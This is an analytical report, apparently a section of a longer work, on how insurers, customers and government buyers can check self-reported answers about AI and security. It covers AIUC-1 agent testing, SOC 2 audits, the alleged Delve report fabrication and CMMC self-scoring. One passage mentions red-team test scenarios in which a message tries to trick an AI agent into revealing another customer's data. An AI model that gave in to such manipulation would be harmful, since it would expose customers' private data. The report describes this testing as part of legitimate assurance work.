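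Even unchecked answers can help predict losses. Marsh McLennan, the parent company of the insurance broker Marsh, compared firms' answers to Marsh's cybersecurity questionnaire with insurance claims. Firms that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to suffer a material cyber event, according to Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025). Asking what kind of MFA a firm uses, and not only whether it uses MFA, also helps. Firms whose MFA could resist phishing, in which attackers trick staff into giving up their login details, were 9% less likely to suffer a breach than firms with weaker MFA.

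Marsh McLennan ranks the questions by "signal strength", which compares the claim rate among firms that answered "no" with the rate among those that answered "yes". This does not measure whether the answers were true. Suppose 500 firms have a security measure and 2% of them make a claim, while another 500 lack it and 4% make a claim. If everyone answers truthfully, the "no" group has twice the claim rate of the "yes" group. If 200 of the firms without the measure say they have it, the "yes" group contains 700 firms and 18 claims, a rate of 2.6%. The "no" group still has a rate of 4%, so the ratio falls from 2 to about 1.6.

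An analyst who sees only the 1.6 can't tell whether 200 firms gave false answers or everyone told the truth about a less effective measure. The comparison also can't establish that the measure prevents breaches, because firms that rehearse for breaches may be better run in other ways. But an insurer can use the question to set a sensible average price even if some firms answer it falsely, as long as the two groups' claim rates differ. The answers are much less useful to a customer who wants to know about one supplier.

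### AI questions and AI exclusions

The AI questions on applications can be much narrower than the ones lawyers recommend. Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications* cites a form from Philadelphia Indemnity, a US insurer. The applicant must estimate the percentage of its revenue that comes from "artificial intelligence software/services" and say whether it uses "Generative AI in producing original content", including for advertising or branding.

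The form does not meaningfully define either kind of AI. According to the Law360 article, insurers may also fail to specify the period they are asking about, or whether AI inside a supplier's service counts. A design agency that used an image generator once last spring might reasonably answer yes or no.

Even with perfect definitions, these two questions would miss important uses of AI. A lender that sells no AI and writes its own advertisements could truthfully answer "0%" and "no" while using a purchased model to reject loan applicants. Neither question matches any of the five test questions, and the two seem better suited to finding technology companies and copyright risks than deployers whose AI makes decisions about people.

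The Law360 article advises applicants to agree on a definition of AI with the insurer and attach it to the form, to date their answers, and to disclose when a supplier won't tell them what AI it uses. This protects applicants from later accusations of lying. It also helps the insurer, who learns more from "we asked our payroll supplier and got no answer" than from a confident "no".

Some insurers may prefer to stop covering AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US market, has offered optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies since January 2026. General liability policies cover claims by outsiders for injury, property damage and certain advertising offences. The broadest exclusion removes all of this cover for harm arising from generative AI, while a narrower one removes only the cover for offences such as libel and copying someone's advertisement.

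An insurer that puts the broad exclusion in every policy has little reason to ask about generative AI on the application, but it will have to ask after a loss. Suppose a hardware shop's chatbot recommends mixing two cleaning products and the fumes injure a customer. An American insurer generally has to prove that the exclusion applies, but the shop holds the record of the chat and has a reason to say that the advice came from an employee. A firm can also have an AI exclusion in its general liability policy and none in its professional indemnity policy, so one insurer may still need answers that another has stopped collecting.

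### Underwriting by testing

An insurer can have someone test a firm's AI instead of asking the firm how it behaves. In 2025, a startup called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, a standard for companies that sell AI agents. Goldman (2025) reports in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* that AIUC planned to offer the standard, audits against it, and insurance priced according to how safe the agent proved to be. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, compared this to crash tests, which independent bodies carry out instead of the carmaker.

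AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls covering safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. An accredited audit firm collects evidence and writes a report each year, while AIUC runs the technical tests, according to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. Certification involves thousands of hostile test scenarios drawn from real incidents, with new tests at least every quarter (CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026)). For example, a message might try to trick an agent into revealing another customer's data.

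ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, says it was the first company to get insurance for such agents on the basis of AIUC-1. Its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. ElevenLabs says in its announcement that the tests confirmed the agents' "robustness", but doesn't say how many they failed.

If the agents had failed none of the tests, and the tests were independent of each other, their true failure rate on tests of this kind would probably be below about 1 in 1,900. That would be reassuring, but an insurer could not use it to predict the number of claims. Testers choose situations in which agents are likely to fail, while most customers calling to move an appointment aren't trying to trick the agent. The insurer would also need to know how often hard situations occur in real calls and what a failure costs. Even so, the test results are based on the agents' behavior, whereas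 an application form would have given the insurer only the company's description of it.

Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the company seeking certification decides which agent, tools and data the certificate covers. The company can meet some of the controls on safety and social effects with documents alone. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which model versions the auditor examined and to request the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Even those results can be three months old, and the company may have changed its model since the test.

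A supplier's certificate also doesn't cover what its customers build. ElevenLabs says agents built on its platform are "up to 75% of the way" to certification, and that one customer certified an agent for property inquiries in four weeks. A letting agency that hasn't certified its own agent could truthfully tell its insurer that its supplier holds AIUC-1, even though nobody has tested the instructions the agency wrote for the agent.

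AIUC earns money at several stages. It wrote the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance they make possible, and it could lose a client if a test is strict. The company seeking certification also chooses its auditor, and audit firms compete for repeat business. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings were too high.

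AIUC's founders reply that the company has a reason to test strictly because claims against certified agents would cost it money. This is reasonable, and credit rating agencies had no comparable stake in the bonds they rated, but the argument's strength depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. In the ElevenLabs announcement, Kvist says "leading insurers" offer the cover. If they pay most of the claims, AIUC has less incentive to test strictly, though the insurers would have good reason to check the tests themselves.

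In October 2026, the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, joined AIUC in launching a certification that the two describe as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an established type of accountant's report on a supplier's controls (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*). Zeltser had objected that AIUC-1 rested on AIUC's own authority, since AIUC accredits the auditors. The AICPA has more standing among auditors, so its backing partly answers that objection, but AIUC still has an interest in selling insurance to the companies that pass.

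### What an insurer can check before a loss

For the five test questions, an insurer can usually get better evidence after a loss than before one:

| Test question | Evidence before a loss | Evidence after a loss |
|---|---|---|
| AI in decisions about people | Software purchases, which can support a "yes" | Stored scores for the person who complained |
| Model and version | The version running on the day of a test | Logs from the day of the loss, if anyone kept them |
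| Human review of each output | The approval step, and a sample of past approvals | The approval record for the output that caused the loss |
| Training on customer data | Contract terms and account settings | The supplier's records, if a court orders their release |
| Incident in the past year | Earlier insurers' claims records, and court filings | Complaints and internal messages |

Human review is much easier to check after a loss, because the insurer can start with the single output that caused the harm. If nobody approved that output, the firm's "yes" on the application was wrong or has stopped being true. A lawsuit by a rejected job applicant can force a firm that denied using AI in hiring to produce the score its software gave. Training on customer data remains hard to check, because the supplier may not be a party to the dispute.

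An insurer can easily check the model version before a loss if the firm cooperates, and can require the firm to keep a dated record of each later change.

Insurers have the most practice checking past incidents, since they routinely ask applicants for claims records written by earlier insurers rather than by the applicant. These records miss any incident the firm paid for itself. They will also miss more AI incidents as more policies exclude them, because a firm has little reason to report a loss its policy doesn't cover.

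## Vendor due-diligence forms and certificates

A business customer can usually get more evidence than an insurer can, because it can delay the purchase until the supplier provides it. Suppose a clinic wants to buy software that listens to consultations and drafts the doctor's notes. The clinic's security staff judge how much harm the supplier could do. Patient recordings are sensitive, so they send the supplier the long version of a standard form. The supplier returns it with policies, an auditor's report and a summary of a penetration test, in which hired testers tried to break into the system. The clinic then follows up on blanks and odd answers. Its lawyers write the most important answers into the contract, ideally with a duty to report incidents and a right to inspect records.

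Suppliers rarely describe how they fill in these forms. One frank account is *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), a post by an anonymous employee of a company that had bought compliance software from a startup called Delve. The company fed its customers' questionnaires into Delve's answering tool, which completed about 70% of the questions using the company's written policies. Those policies were templates that the company knew were inaccurate but had adopted because nobody had time to rewrite them. As a result, the company claimed on the forms that it had done a 200-hour penetration test and regularly practiced restoring backups, neither of which had happened.

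Quite a few large customers never looked at the company's audit report. Others asked for the penetration test and the latest risk assessment. The company couldn't produce honest versions and lost several deals, so these requests exposed what its dozens of false answers had hidden. Delve denies the post's main accusations, which concern its audits, but this part is easier to believe because the author is admitting to the company's own false answers.

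### The standard forms

If every customer wrote its own form, a supplier with 200 customers would have to fill in 200 different forms. Standard forms let the supplier write its answers once and reuse them, but reused answers may be out of date or may not fit the product the customer is buying.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that writes security standards for cloud services, publishes a form for AI systems called the AI-CAIQ. Each question maps to a control (a policy, procedure or technical measure) in the group's AI Controls Matrix, and companies can use the form to assess themselves or their vendors, according to the group's *AICM and AI-CAIQ FAQ* (2025). The page for the current version, *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026), gives "Are audit policies reviewed annually?" as a sample question. The form also has a section where the supplier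 justifies its answers and provides evidence.

A supplier could support a "yes" to that question with just a dated policy and a record of each review. But it could review its audit policy every year without ever auditing its chatbot. Another control on the same page, "Implement model integrity checks", concerns the AI more directly. A customer could ask for the records of those checks, which should show whether anyone had altered the model's files.

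Shared Assessments, a membership organisation for people who manage supplier risk, licenses the Standardized Information Gathering (SIG) questionnaire. It comes in short and long versions and covers about twenty risk areas, including AI. Shared Assessments also sells companion test procedures for checking the answers. A customer that uses only the questionnaire, even the long version, is relying on what the vendor reports about itself.

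Universities often use HECVAT, a free spreadsheet that higher-education technology groups maintain. Version 4, from 2025, added questions about AI, including whether the customer can switch off the product's AI features and whether the supplier can remove sensitive data from the model on request. A university can check the first answer in a trial account within minutes. The second is much harder, because deleting a file from a database doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. If a supplier answers "yes", the university should ask how it removes the data. HECVAT has space for explanations and requests supporting documents, such as an audit report.

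### What an auditor's signature adds

A supplier can back its answers in three common ways, and none of them normally involves testing the AI's output:

| | Self-assessment in a public registry | SOC 2 report | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who backs it | The supplier | An accounting firm | A certification body |
| What they examine | The supplier's own answers | Security controls that the supplier describes | How the supplier manages AI: policies, risk assessments, responsibilities |
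| Period | The date of the answers | One date (Type I) or several months (Type II) | Three years, with yearly checks |
| AI system tested? | No | Usually not | No, though the auditor looks for evidence that the supplier tests it |

The Cloud Security Alliance runs a public registry called STAR, where suppliers can post completed self-assessments. Publishing the answers doesn't verify them, but former employees and competitors can read them and may recognize false ones. A customer can also compare the published answers with what the supplier told it and find any contradictions.

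DeepDelver explains who is supposed to write each part of a SOC 2 report. The auditor writes the opinion at the front. The supplier's managers sign a statement that the report is accurate to their knowledge, and the supplier describes its systems and lists its controls. The auditor then designs a test for each control and records the result. The supplier can add information at the end. In a Type I report, the auditor judges only whether the controls are suitably designed, while a Type II report also includes tests of whether they worked over the period the report covers.

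Every SOC 2 report covers security, but the supplier decides whether to include other subjects, such as privacy or the accuracy of data processing. The clinic could therefore receive a clean report from an auditor who tested how staff approve software changes but never compared the drafted notes with what patients said. The clinic should check whether the report's system description includes the note-drafting model. The combined SOC 2 and AIUC-1 certification, launched in October 2026, adds AIUC-1's technical tests of AI agents.

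ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 international standard for managing AI. To certify a supplier, an auditor checks, for example, whether it has assessed how its AI could affect people and has made someone responsible for the risks. The certificate is better evidence about AI than an ordinary SOC 2 report, but a certified supplier's product can still be inaccurate. The certificate's stated scope may include only some of the supplier's products. A customer can ask for the "statement of applicability", in which the supplier lists the controls it applies and justifies the ones it leaves out.

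### The Delve affair

These signatures are useful only if the auditor did the work. In 2026, Delve's critics accused it of selling audits in which nobody had.

Delve, a company that reached a valuation of $300 million, helped other companies get SOC 2 reports and similar certificates. In late December 2025, someone anonymously emailed a few hundred of its clients, claiming that Delve had exposed a spreadsheet linking to their confidential audit reports and that the reports were fraudulent. Karun Kaushik, one of Delve's founders, wrote to clients a few days later. He confirmed that human error had made public a document linking to draft audit reports, but called the email's claims false and said the clients' reports were valid.

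Several clients then shared what they knew and analysed the leaked files. DeepDelver published the results in March 2026, accusing Delve of inventing evidence of board meetings, security tests and staff training. DeepDelver also alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions and that audit firms signed them without real checks.

DeepDelver found that 493 of the 494 leaked SOC 2 reports contained the same stock sentence about security software on staff devices. The most widely repeated version of this finding, that 493 reports were nearly identical, overstates it. The sentence appears in the system description, which the supplier is supposed to write but for which many compliance companies provide templates. Shared wording there shows that clients did little writing, but doesn't by itself show that an auditor did no testing.

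The auditors' test results are more damaging. According to DeepDelver, the tests and conclusions were the same in all 259 Type II reports, including a sentence with a missing word. Every report said that four controls could not be tested because the relevant event, such as a customer leaving, had never happened. Even if each company had a 99% chance of keeping all its customers during the audit period, the chance that all 259 did so would be about 7%. Another control required cyber insurance, which an auditor could have checked by asking to see the policy, but every report said it was impossible to test because there had been no incidents.

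DeepDelver also found drafts that already contained the auditor's verdict, although the client had not yet described its company. Delve replied that it only runs an automation platform, that draft templates are not pre-filled evidence, and that final reports are "issued solely by independent, licensed auditors", according to *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* by WeMoral, which sells whistleblowing software. This would be a good defence if the auditors did their own tests and rewrote the conclusions before signing, but DeepDelver says they signed the same template. Comparing the leaked drafts with the clients' final reports would do much to settle the dispute.

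The role of the audit firms is also disputed. DeepDelver says that over 99% of Delve's recent clients went through one of two firms, Accorp or Gradient, and that the drafts already contained Accorp's licence number. Accorp has publicly denied any affiliation with Delve, according to Development Corporate, a consultancy.

The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that the founders called the posts "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower" in a video on 3 April. They also said the posts mixed fabricated claims with screenshots taken out of context. Y Combinator, the startup accelerator that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory, which Kocalar described as "parting ways".

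A reporter contacted all 11 clients named in the post, and none of the handful who replied stood by Delve, according to Gazetteer SF's *Doomsday for Delve*. This is weak evidence of fraud, since any client would want to distance itself from the scandal. One client, Scape, told its users that its security controls "exist and operate independently of Delve" (*Our response to the Delve compliance report*, 2026). That may well be true, since a company with a worthless report can still have good security, but Scape's users then had only the company's own statement to rely on.

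At least one lawsuit names Delve. In *White and Beltran v. Mercor*, a proposed class action in federal court in Texas, the plaintiffs allege that Delve systematically fabricated certifications, and they rely on many of the same claims as DeepDelver's post. When ComplianceHub reviewed the case in April 2026, the allegations were unproven and no court had found any defendant liable. WeMoral reports a second class action naming Delve, filed in northern California on 21 April. The law firm Hausfeld filed a suit against Mercor and others there the same day, but the firm's summary in *Mercor Data Breach* doesn't mention Delve, so it is unclear whether WeMoral means this case.

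### Why one customer could not have seen it

If DeepDelver is right, a customer reading a single report would have struggled to notice the problem. The missing word looks like a typo, and "no customers left" is believable for one company. The pattern became obvious only when the leak made it possible to compare hundreds of reports.

Accountants are supposed to catch this kind of failure through peer review, in which one firm examines another's work. In May 2026, the AICPA warned reviewers about firms that rely too heavily on compliance platforms. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that audits with identical reports, risk assessments and tests fail to meet professional standards if the auditor did not tailor them to the client's risks. The article doesn't name Delve. According to the article, one SOC 2 file is often not enough for a review,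 and reviewers who see signs of higher risk may need to compare several, often about five.

Comparing five files would easily expose a firm that copies every report, but it would work less well on a firm that copies only some. If a firm copied 20% of its reports from one template, five reports chosen at random would include two or more copies only about 26% of the time. A new accounting firm's first review is also ordinarily not due until 18 months after it enrols, according to Lema's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms*. Until that review, a customer who checks that the firm is enrolled learns nothing about the quality of its audits.

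Price and speed are simpler warning signs. DeepDelver says Delve first quoted $15,000 for a SOC 2 report, then cut the price to $6,000 and added an ISO 27001 certificate (for information security) and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole $6,000 went to the penetration test, that would be only $30 an hour. Customers rarely see what a supplier paid for its audit, but they can ask when the work started and finished, who did it, and what the auditor tested.

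Many procurement teams demand a SOC 2 report and ask nothing further once they have it, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. The podcaster McKenzie, in *Delve into compliance theatre*, argues that compliance regimes designed to spread from firm to firm brought many more companies into SOC 2 and created a market for cheap compliance. Suppliers have little reason to pay for a thorough report if their customers never read it.

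### Suppliers of suppliers

Even an honest supplier may be unable to answer questions about its AI, because it usually buys the model from someone else. The clinic's note-taking company might send each transcript to a gateway, which forwards it to a frontier developer. If the clinic asks whether anyone trains on its patients' data, the note-taking company will probably repeat the developer's terms, because it can't see the developer's training records either.

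Matching answers from several suppliers are not independent confirmation if they all rely on the same source. Suppose eight of the clinic's ten software suppliers use the same developer's model, and all eight say that nobody trains on the clinic's data because they are relying on the same set of terms. If those terms make an exception for conversations that users have rated, all eight answers could be wrong.

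SOC 2 reports often leave the same gap. An auditor can exclude a subcontractor's controls and list what the supplier assumes the subcontractor does. This is normal and permitted, since a small software company can't make a cloud provider submit to its auditor. But the clinic then also needs the subcontractor's report, and perhaps one from the next company in the chain.

The Texas lawsuit concerns a chain of this kind. LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects software to many different AI models, had obtained its SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certifications through Delve. In March 2026, attackers obtained LiteLLM's publishing credentials and released two malicious versions, which were available for about 40 minutes. The companies affected included Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for AI developers. A criminal group claimed to have taken about four terabytes of Mercor's data,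 including source code, video interviews and identity documents. Meta paused its work with Mercor.

Mercor was not a Delve customer, so a developer that hired Mercor could have read every answer on its form without seeing Delve's name. The plaintiffs allege that LiteLLM's certificates misled companies further down the chain, but even a genuine audit might not have prevented the attack, because auditors test a sample of controls over past months and don't watch each software release. They might have noticed weak protection of the publishing credentials, if those were in scope.

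A customer can ask to see the supplier's contract with its model provider, with the prices removed, and the account settings. These can at least confirm that the provider made the promise to this supplier. The customer can also require notice before the supplier changes providers.

### Does the contract make up for weak checking?

Defenders of the forms can reasonably say that a customer doesn't need to verify every answer, because putting the answers in the contract gives the supplier a reason to tell the truth, much like Grossman's seller who promises to pay for failures.

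Whether liability deters a supplier from lying depends heavily on how much it would have to pay. Software contracts often cap the supplier's liability at about a year's fees. Suppose a false answer wins a contract that brings the supplier $50,000 in profit, the cap is $80,000, and there is a 10% chance that the customer loses $1 million, discovers the falsehood and wins in court. Without the cap, the supplier's expected cost would be $100,000, so lying wouldn't pay. With the cap, the expected cost is $8,000, so the supplier is $42,000 better off lying.

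Courts may refuse to apply a liability cap to fraud, but the customer generally has to prove that the supplier knew its answer was false or didn't care whether it was true. That could be difficult if software filled in the form from a template policy. The contract may also exclude earlier statements, in which case a form not attached to it may have little legal effect. A startup that has lost its customers may have no money to pay damages.

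The customer still has to answer to its own clients and regulators. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may be liable. Mondaq's legal commentary *The Delve Scandal* advises customers to interpret SOC 2 reports rather than just collect them. A clinic that filed its supplier's report without reading it would struggle to show that it had been careful.

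The defence works better for promises about the future, such as "we will not train on customer data, and will delete it within 30 days", which applies for the whole contract. "We do not train on customer data" describes only the supplier's practice on the day it signs. A higher liability cap for breaches of the longer promise would give the supplier more reason to keep it. Large customers can often negotiate such terms, but a small clinic will probably have to accept the supplier's standard contract.

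### The five test questions

For most of the test questions, a customer learns more by requesting a specific record than by collecting another certificate:

| Test question | What a certificate may add | What to request |
|---|---|---|
| AI in decisions about people | An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor looks for an assessment of effects on people | A list of every score, ranking or recommendation the product makes |
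| Model and version | Very little | The exact version in use, and notice before it changes |
| Human review of each output | A SOC 2 auditor tests this only if the supplier lists it as a control | Approval records for outputs the customer picks |
| Training on customer data | A SOC 2 auditor may cover the supplier's handling of data, but often not the model provider's | The contract with the model provider, and the account settings |
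| Incident in the past year | A Type II auditor may examine the incident log for the audit period | The log itself, with an agreed definition of "incident" |

The supplier may be unable to say whether its AI affects decisions about people, because the customer controls how staff use the product. A company that sells CV-scoring software knows that its software produces a score, but not whether a particular employer rejects everyone below 60. The employer has to answer that question itself, including when its insurer asks.

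Human review is easier to check if the supplier's staff do it. The clinic could choose 20 notes from last month and ask who approved each one and when. If the clinic's own doctors are supposed to do the review, the supplier can provide the approval times but can't promise that the doctors read the notes.

A clean audit report is poor evidence that a supplier had no AI incidents. SOC 2 auditors focus mainly on security, so a chatbot that gave hundreds of customers the wrong price might never appear in the log they examine. All 259 leaked Delve reports also used the same sentence to state that no security incidents had occurred.

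## Procurement audits

Standard public contracts often give the buyer the right to inspect a software supplier's records, which a private buyer such as a clinic has to negotiate. The Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2020) introduced a clause requiring contractors to give government assessors access to their facilities, systems and staff for close examinations of their cybersecurity. Contractors must pass the same terms on to relevant subcontractors, so the government's access extends further down the supply chain than a private customer's usually does.

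These rights depend on officials putting the right clauses in the contract. *Defense Industrial Base Controlled Unclassified Information Protection and Cybersecurity Assessment*, a 2020 presentation by two government assessors, Mason and Salmon, lists contracts without the basic clause on protecting sensitive data first among its most concerning findings. The assessors asked what the department could do if a firm with such a contract protected nothing. The 2020 rule also exempts contracts solely for off-the-shelf commercial products, so an agency that buys a standard AI product may have no inspection rights unless it asks for them.

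### The False Claims Act

Public buyers in the United States can also penalize lies more heavily than most private customers can. The False Claims Act applies when a firm knowingly submits a false claim for government payment or makes a false statement that is material to such a claim. A firm acts "knowingly" if it knew the statement was false, deliberately avoided finding out, or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The government doesn't have to prove that the firm intended to defraud anyone.

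A firm that loses in court owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. An insider can start the case by filing a sealed complaint on the government's behalf. The Justice Department then investigates and decides whether to take over the case. The whistleblower usually gets 15 to 25% of the money recovered if the department takes over, and 25 to 30% if it doesn't. If a false statement cost an agency $500,000, the firm would owe $1.5 million before penalties. The whistleblower would get $225,000 to $375,000 if the government took over the case and recovered that sum.

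In 2025, MORSE Corp, a defense contractor in Massachusetts, settled a cybersecurity case for $4.6 million, a sum that Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* also reports. According to the Justice Department, the company had scored its own security at 104 out of 110 in January 2021. In July 2022, its consultant told it that the true score was -142. MORSE didn't correct the score until June 2023, three months after it received a government subpoena. The whistleblower received $851,000, or 18.5% of the settlement.

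Hive Systems, which sells cybersecurity services, points out that a firm can be liable for a false certification even if nobody breaks into its network.

The Act also gives firms some reason to find out what AI they use. A firm could be reckless if it signs a statement about its AI without asking any department what AI it uses. But ordinary carelessness isn't enough for liability, so a firm that searched sensibly and missed one employee's private chatbot account would probably not be liable. Vague statements such as "our AI is reliable" are also hard to punish.

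### How defense contractors score themselves

MORSE's score came from the best-documented system for comparing firms' own answers with inspection results. Since 2017, defense contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information have had to meet 110 security requirements written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A firm that meets all of them scores 110. Each unmet requirement subtracts one, three or five points, depending on how serious the gap is, and a firm that meets none scores -203. With minor exceptions, a partly met requirement counts as unmet.

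The department has three levels of confidence in a score:

- For a basic assessment, the contractor scores itself.
- For a medium assessment, government assessors read the firm's security plan and question its staff.
- For a high assessment, they also visit the firm and watch over employees' shoulders to see whether the controls work.

A high assessment takes most of a week on site. Under the schedule Mason and Salmon describe, the firm gets at least 30 days' notice and has two weeks after the visit to dispute the preliminary findings. The firm can use the notice period to repair its systems, which is good for security but means that a high inspection score doesn't prove the firm's earlier self-assessment was right.

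Outside audits found many gaps. A 2019 audit by the department's Inspector General found that contractors did not consistently implement the requirements, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In 2022 the Inspector General reviewed ten research contractors and found all ten in violation, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Ten firms are too few to estimate a rate for the industry, and a firm is in violation if it misses even one of the 110 requirements. Still, the department had been paying these firms on the understanding that they complied.

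The most common failure Mason and Salmon's team found was incomplete multi-factor authentication, the control that Travelers said was missing at ICS. Their top five also included failing to set or enforce a policy against employees installing their own software. Contractors with that gap would struggle to say which AI tools their staff use.

Mason and Salmon's team planned to measure the gap between the score each firm gave itself and the score it received on inspection, but their presentation includes no results. An average gap would be more useful than the MORSE case, which became public because its gap was so large.

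### Why the department added outside assessors

Government inspectors could visit only a small number of firms. In the 2020 fiscal year, they planned 110 assessments and had completed 53 by mid-June. The Department of Defense relies on about 200,000 companies, though many never hold the sensitive information that the requirements protect.

The Defense Department established the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 and simplified it in 2024. Under the 2024 version, firms with only basic contract information assess themselves against 15 requirements. Many firms with more sensitive information would need a certificate from an accredited private assessor, who examines records, interviews employees and tests selected controls. The certificate generally lasts three years. The government itself would assess firms working on the most critical programs.

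Contractors pay their assessors, so CMMC has the same conflict of interest as SOC 2 reports. But the department sets the requirements, so a contractor can't choose a short list of easy controls the way a SOC 2 client can. An accreditation body under contract to the department also oversees the assessors.

Self-assessment became part of the new program in November 2025, and outside assessment was due to follow on 10 November 2026. By late 2025, the program had only 92 approved assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors. The GAO warned that the department had no documented plan for a shortage. Officials said they could grant waivers, but the GAO replied that frequent waivers could defeat the program's purpose of checking that firms comply.

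### Higher scores, less confidence

Contractors' own scores have risen quickly. MeriTalk (2026) reports on an annual survey of 302 defense contractors that CyberSheath, which sells cybersecurity compliance services, commissioned from Merrill Research. Only 67% of the firms had submitted a score.

| Year | Average self-reported score | Extremely or very confident that the score is accurate |
|---|---|---|
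| 2024 | -12 | 94% |
| 2025 | +33 | 89% |
| 2026 | +51 | 65% |

The average score of +51 is 59 points short of full compliance. A firm would lose about that many points by missing twelve of the most serious requirements. About a third of the firms that had submitted a score were less than very confident in it.

Falling confidence doesn't necessarily mean the scores are getting less accurate. A firm that was sure of its score in 2024 may never have examined it closely, and may have since learned what the requirements mean by preparing for an outside assessment. Executives may also have become more careful after settlements like MORSE's. The survey can't separate these explanations, and CyberSheath benefits if contractors doubt their own work.

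The survey also found that 37% of the contractors that had undergone an outside assessment did not pass at the first attempt, although nearly all of the assessed firms had paid for help preparing. Firms that seek an assessment before they have to are probably better prepared than most, so the first-time failure rate across all contractors could be higher.

### The pause in July 2026

On 13 July 2026, the Pentagon suspended the outside assessments four months before they were due to start. Its *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) cited "prohibitive compliance costs" that it said were driving innovative companies out of defense work. Officials had to remove the assessment requirements from current solicitations and contracts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). Contractors must still meet the NIST requirements and score themselves,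 and the government still inspects some of them.

The Pentagon cited Small Business Administration estimates that certification costs a small firm $593,800 with an outside assessment and about $388,600 with a self-assessment. If those figures are right, a firm that assesses itself still pays about two-thirds as much.

The Pentagon had earlier estimated that a small company's first outside assessment would cost about $102,000, including roughly $31,000 for the assessor. That figure excludes the cost of meeting the NIST requirements, on the grounds that contractors should have met them years ago. CSIS says some critics confuse the two costs. A firm that truthfully scored 110 would have little left to fix, so a large bill for fixes suggests that a firm's score was low or inaccurate.

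Still, the smaller cost matters to a company that has never had a defense contract, because it must pay for the assessment before it can compete, while established suppliers can spread the expense over existing work. CSIS also reports that large contractors have demanded the higher certification from subcontractors that don't currently need the sensitive information.

Self-assessment with occasional inspections resembles Townsend's random checks, and it can be cheap. In 2020, the department put the cost of its basic, medium and high assessments at $16 million a year and that of CMMC at $6.5 billion, about 400 times as much. However, CMMC would have covered far more firms in depth.

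But inspections this rare deter lying only if the penalties are very large. Suppose the government inspects 110 firms a year, chosen at random from 50,000, so that each firm has a 0.22% chance of inspection. A firm can then expect to profit from a lie worth $10,000 a year unless the penalty exceeds about $4.5 million. Whistleblowers raise the odds of detection. Ramish and Prince (2026) argue in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* that the certification pause may increase contractors' exposure under the False Claims Act, because their own statements will face more scrutiny.

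The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said that more than half of the over 1,100 responses to its consultation favored a pause and some reform (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). Davies also criticized CMMC for checking security at only one point in time, when security has to be continuous. Private assessors asked how the department would now prove that contractors follow the rules, and Davies conceded that the department still had to work that out.

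The review was supposed to take 60 days. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that its task force had produced short- and medium-term options by late October. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* lists among them clearer marking of sensitive information, more consistent guidance for assessors, credit for overlapping certifications, and possibly a narrower restart of outside assessments. As of 30 October, the department had approved none of these changes and set no new deadline.

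### What AI contracts require

US agencies have no list of 110 requirements for AI. Their main instructions come from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office. Its April 2025 memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, tells agencies to ban suppliers from training commercial AI on non-public agency data without the agency's explicit consent. It also tells them to write contracts that let them monitor a system's performance, and to get notice before a supplier adds new AI features.

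The same memorandum is weaker on AI that an agency didn't set out to buy. If a consultant might use a chatbot to draft a report, the agency can decide whether the risk justifies asking bidders to disclose such use, and if it doesn't ask, it may never find out.

OMB's December 2025 memorandum, M-26-04, requires agencies buying large language models to get basic documents, including the supplier's acceptable use policy and a model, system or data card, which summarises how the developer built or tested the product. Agencies must also get a way to report bad outputs. For some purchases, they can ask for more detail about training and evaluations. Most of this information is self-reported, since the developer writes the documents and chooses which test results to include.

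The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can buy from, proposed tougher terms in March 2026. Its draft clause required contractors to disclose the AI systems they use to perform a contract, banned training on government data, and let the government run its own tests for problems such as bias and inaccuracy. The testing right is the most valuable for verification because the agency can choose the questions and see the answers. The draft also made contractors responsible for the companies that supply their models, although a small reseller would have little power to make a frontier developer comply.

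Agencies also need people who know which terms to ask for. In a separate 2026 report on AI acquisitions, the GAO recommended that agencies collect lessons from their AI purchases and apply them to later ones. Without these lessons, each purchasing team has to learn for itself which supplier answers it could check and which rights it should have demanded.

Britain's central government relies more on questions. Its procurement guidance, first issued in 2024, includes optional questions that buyers can ask bidders about whether they used AI to write their tender and whether AI is part of the service they propose. The answers are for information only and aren't scored, so honesty is less likely to hurt a bidder than it might be on a scored form. But asking these questions doesn't give the buyer evidence or the right to test anything. An agency that wants evidence or testing rights has to add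 them to the contract.

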